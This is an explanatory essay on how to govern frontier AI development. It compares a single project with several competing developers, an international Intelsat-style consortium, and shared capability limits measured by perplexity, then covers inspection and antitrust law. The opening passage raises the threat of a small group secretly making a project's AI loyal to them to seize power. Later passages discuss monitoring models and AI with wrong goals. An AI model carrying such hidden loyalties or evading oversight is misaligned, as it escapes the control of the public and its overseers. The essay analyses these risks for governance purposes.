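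A single project would concentrate power much more than several competing projects would. No Western rival would have the knowledge and motivation to expose its misconduct, and the public would have no other source of comparable AI. It would probably also work closely with the president's administration. Davidson and Hadshar worry that a small group could use such a project to stage a coup, perhaps by secretly making its AI loyal to them. Lawmakers could impose checks and balances, but a project with no competitors might be able to ignore them once it was powerful enough.

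Merging developers into one project could make their models more or less secure. Thieves would have fewer organisations to attack, and the project could spend more on defending itself. But it would also be a more tempting target, and it might offer more ways in if it employed more people than all the companies it replaced. Davidson and Hadshar think the US government could instead provide strong security for several developers, or require it of them.

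Overall, they think it very unclear whether a single project would be better, but they tentatively guess it would be worse because it would concentrate power. They also expect how well either arrangement is run to matter more than the number of projects. Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher might accept more concentrated power to reduce it.

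### Objections to keeping several projects

Readers challenged the analysis on an online forum. One compared building a very capable AI to drawing from an urn of safe and unsafe systems, where every extra project means more chances to draw an unsafe one, even if nobody is racing. This reader thought attackers had an advantage over defenders, so a safe AI built three months earlier would offer little protection against an unsafe one.

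A defender of multiple projects replied that one good developer might be enough to save the rest. It could find and share a way to make AI safe, produce convincing evidence of a danger, or prove that a careful company can compete. The critic estimated that sharing a way to make AI safe, if it happened, would have about a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, compared with about 30% for convincing evidence of a danger and 20% for proof that a careful company can compete. But the critic doubted that companies would share valuable discoveries with competitors and had seen no race to the top on safety.

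The defender later became more worried about racing and guessed that two projects would probably be better than either one or six. This is a weaker case for variety than the one in the original note. Two projects would still allow a rival to expose misconduct or try another method, but they could not include every institutional form.

The critic's argument about security is harder to answer. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. If there are three projects and the attacker divides its effort, its chance against each might drop to 33%, but its chance of at least one theft is

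1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%

One reply was that the exact comparison matters less than whether each project is secure enough, and that the US government could probably protect two to five projects well. If so, the security argument supports limiting the number of developers, but not necessarily to one.

Another reader thought a single project would greatly slow progress and saw that as a major advantage, because safety researchers would have more time. The reader's example was fusion energy research, which they said slowed down once one group's preferred reactor design had won most of the government money. Others replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and materials. If the reader is right about fusion, the example also shows a drawback, since a single funder may stop paying for designs that would have worked better.

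The safety of a single project would also depend on who ran it. Some readers expected the US administration to appoint managers who didn't take the risks seriously. With several developers, a bad appointment at one would leave the others in place. But if there were only one project, a government that wanted to stop AI development would have to stop only that one.

Someone in the discussion also suggested a compromise in which one closely monitored project would do the initial training and safety testing, and more than five private companies would adapt its models and sell access to them. The project could not sell services or lobby politicians. This would end the race to train the most capable Western model while preserving some variety in how companies use it. But any flaw in the original model would affect the customers of all those companies.

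### An international project

A later note, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, explores how to keep the advantages of a single developer without giving one country control. Its model is Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites together. The author tentatively favours the idea and describes the note as work in progress.

The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are important to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could invest and join. The organisation would hire one or more companies to build the AI, and members would need its permission for any other training run above 10²⁷ operations.

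That limit is about 160 times the computation used to train Apertus, so most charities and public projects could continue much as they do now. The plan would therefore eliminate independent developers mainly at the frontier.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would have no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the founders together would hold 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed.

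The project would spread its computers across member countries, with half in the United States. All the founders' leaders could shut the computers down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, which should make it harder for one government to take everything. The author concedes that the United States might reject shared control of the off switch, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

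The main benefit would be that the project, with no competitor close behind, could slow down while AI was rapidly improving itself. The author thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be extremely valuable, but worries mainly about bureaucracy, bad decisions, concentrated power and how unusual the arrangement would be.

The author has become more hesitant about the proposal since writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to produce AI that does what people want. The proposal also depends on the United States accepting limits on a technology in which it leads. According to the note, other countries could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking equipment, though many such threats seem unlikely today.

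### Several developers under common limits

A third option would keep several developers but limit how far each could advance until it had better safeguards. To match the 5.9% risk from three developers in the earlier table, nine developers would each need a risk of about 0.67% instead of 2%. Common limits would therefore have to remove about two-thirds of each developer's risk to lower the total as much as closing six of the nine would, but the field would keep nine possible sources of discovery.

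On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for these limits but also says that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two main principles are that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before it passed each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

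OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. For each word or fragment in a test document, the model gives some probability, p, to the one that actually comes next. Then

loss = −average of ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct fragment a 25% chance would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower scores. Developers can compare their scores only if they use the same text and count the fragments the same way.

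Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate, and that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Developers measure loss before that stage of training, so a company that had reached the limit could keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning without changing its score.

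A limit based on one poor measure could also make every developer careless in the same way. Using several measures would reduce that risk, and Kaplan notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using loss together with other measures. It would also help if the rules specified what a developer had to demonstrate, such as that people could still monitor its models, but let it choose the technique. That would preserve more technical variety.

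Constantin points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. These gaps matter because, in the racing model, when nobody knows anyone's capability, a team gains by breaking an agreement on complete safety if µ is less than en. Those are the same conditions in which the teams would cut corners without an agreement.

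Checking compliance requires information that can make a race more dangerous. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing the scores gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In the racing model, revealing everyone's capability can raise or lower the risk, depending on the enmity between developers and how much skill matters. But the model doesn't include an agreement to enforce, and developers are unlikely to honour a limit if they can't tell whether their rivals are doing so.

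Outside inspectors could provide some of the benefit without revealing everything to competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how a developer divides its computing power. The company plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside it, with access comparable to its own risk teams'. Similar inspectors at every developer could report, without publishing exact results, whether the developer had kept to a limit.

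### Cooperation and antitrust law

American competition law could stop developers from agreeing on limits among themselves. The legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp argues in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (The Monopoly Problem, 2026) that a simple private agreement to restrain innovation is unlikely to work. Courts have generally not supported such agreements, though a grave enough threat might change their view. Hovenkamp also thinks competing companies can't be trusted to choose the right amount of innovation, because they would choose the most profitable amount.

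Hovenkamp prefers a standards-setting body, perhaps with government members. About 600 private standards bodies operate in the United States, and courts usually accept reasonable safety standards. In one case, a court upheld construction standards for commercial refrigerators that gave manufacturers clear requirements in advance and helped states write their own rules. Members of such a body can agree not to use an unsafe product, and insurers sometimes refuse to cover products that don't meet its standards. A rule that developers must be able to monitor a model before releasing it would fit this pattern fairly well. A fixed ceiling on capability would look more like an agreement to restrain innovation.

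Developers have already begun to cooperate on safety. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Dario Amodei had just called on the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill from a Republican and a Democratic senator that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for developers that share information about threats. Agreeing on a common limit goes much further than sharing warnings, so developers might need a broader exemption to do it, or the government might need to set the limit itself.

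Critics suspect that the largest companies also want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, says the companies want "cartel-like policy" (*AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, Information Age, 2026). The companies could have a selfish motive even if the danger is real, because a limit could protect both the public and the market leaders.

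Hovenkamp describes how makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring once organised votes in a fire safety standards association to keep out plastic pipes, regardless of their merits. The association later reversed its decision under the threat of antitrust action, and plastic pipes are now common. Large AI developers could similarly vote for safeguards that only they could afford, which would drive out charities and public projects without making the leading models safer. Giving votes to smaller developers and outside testers would make that harder, as would stricter rules for more capable models.
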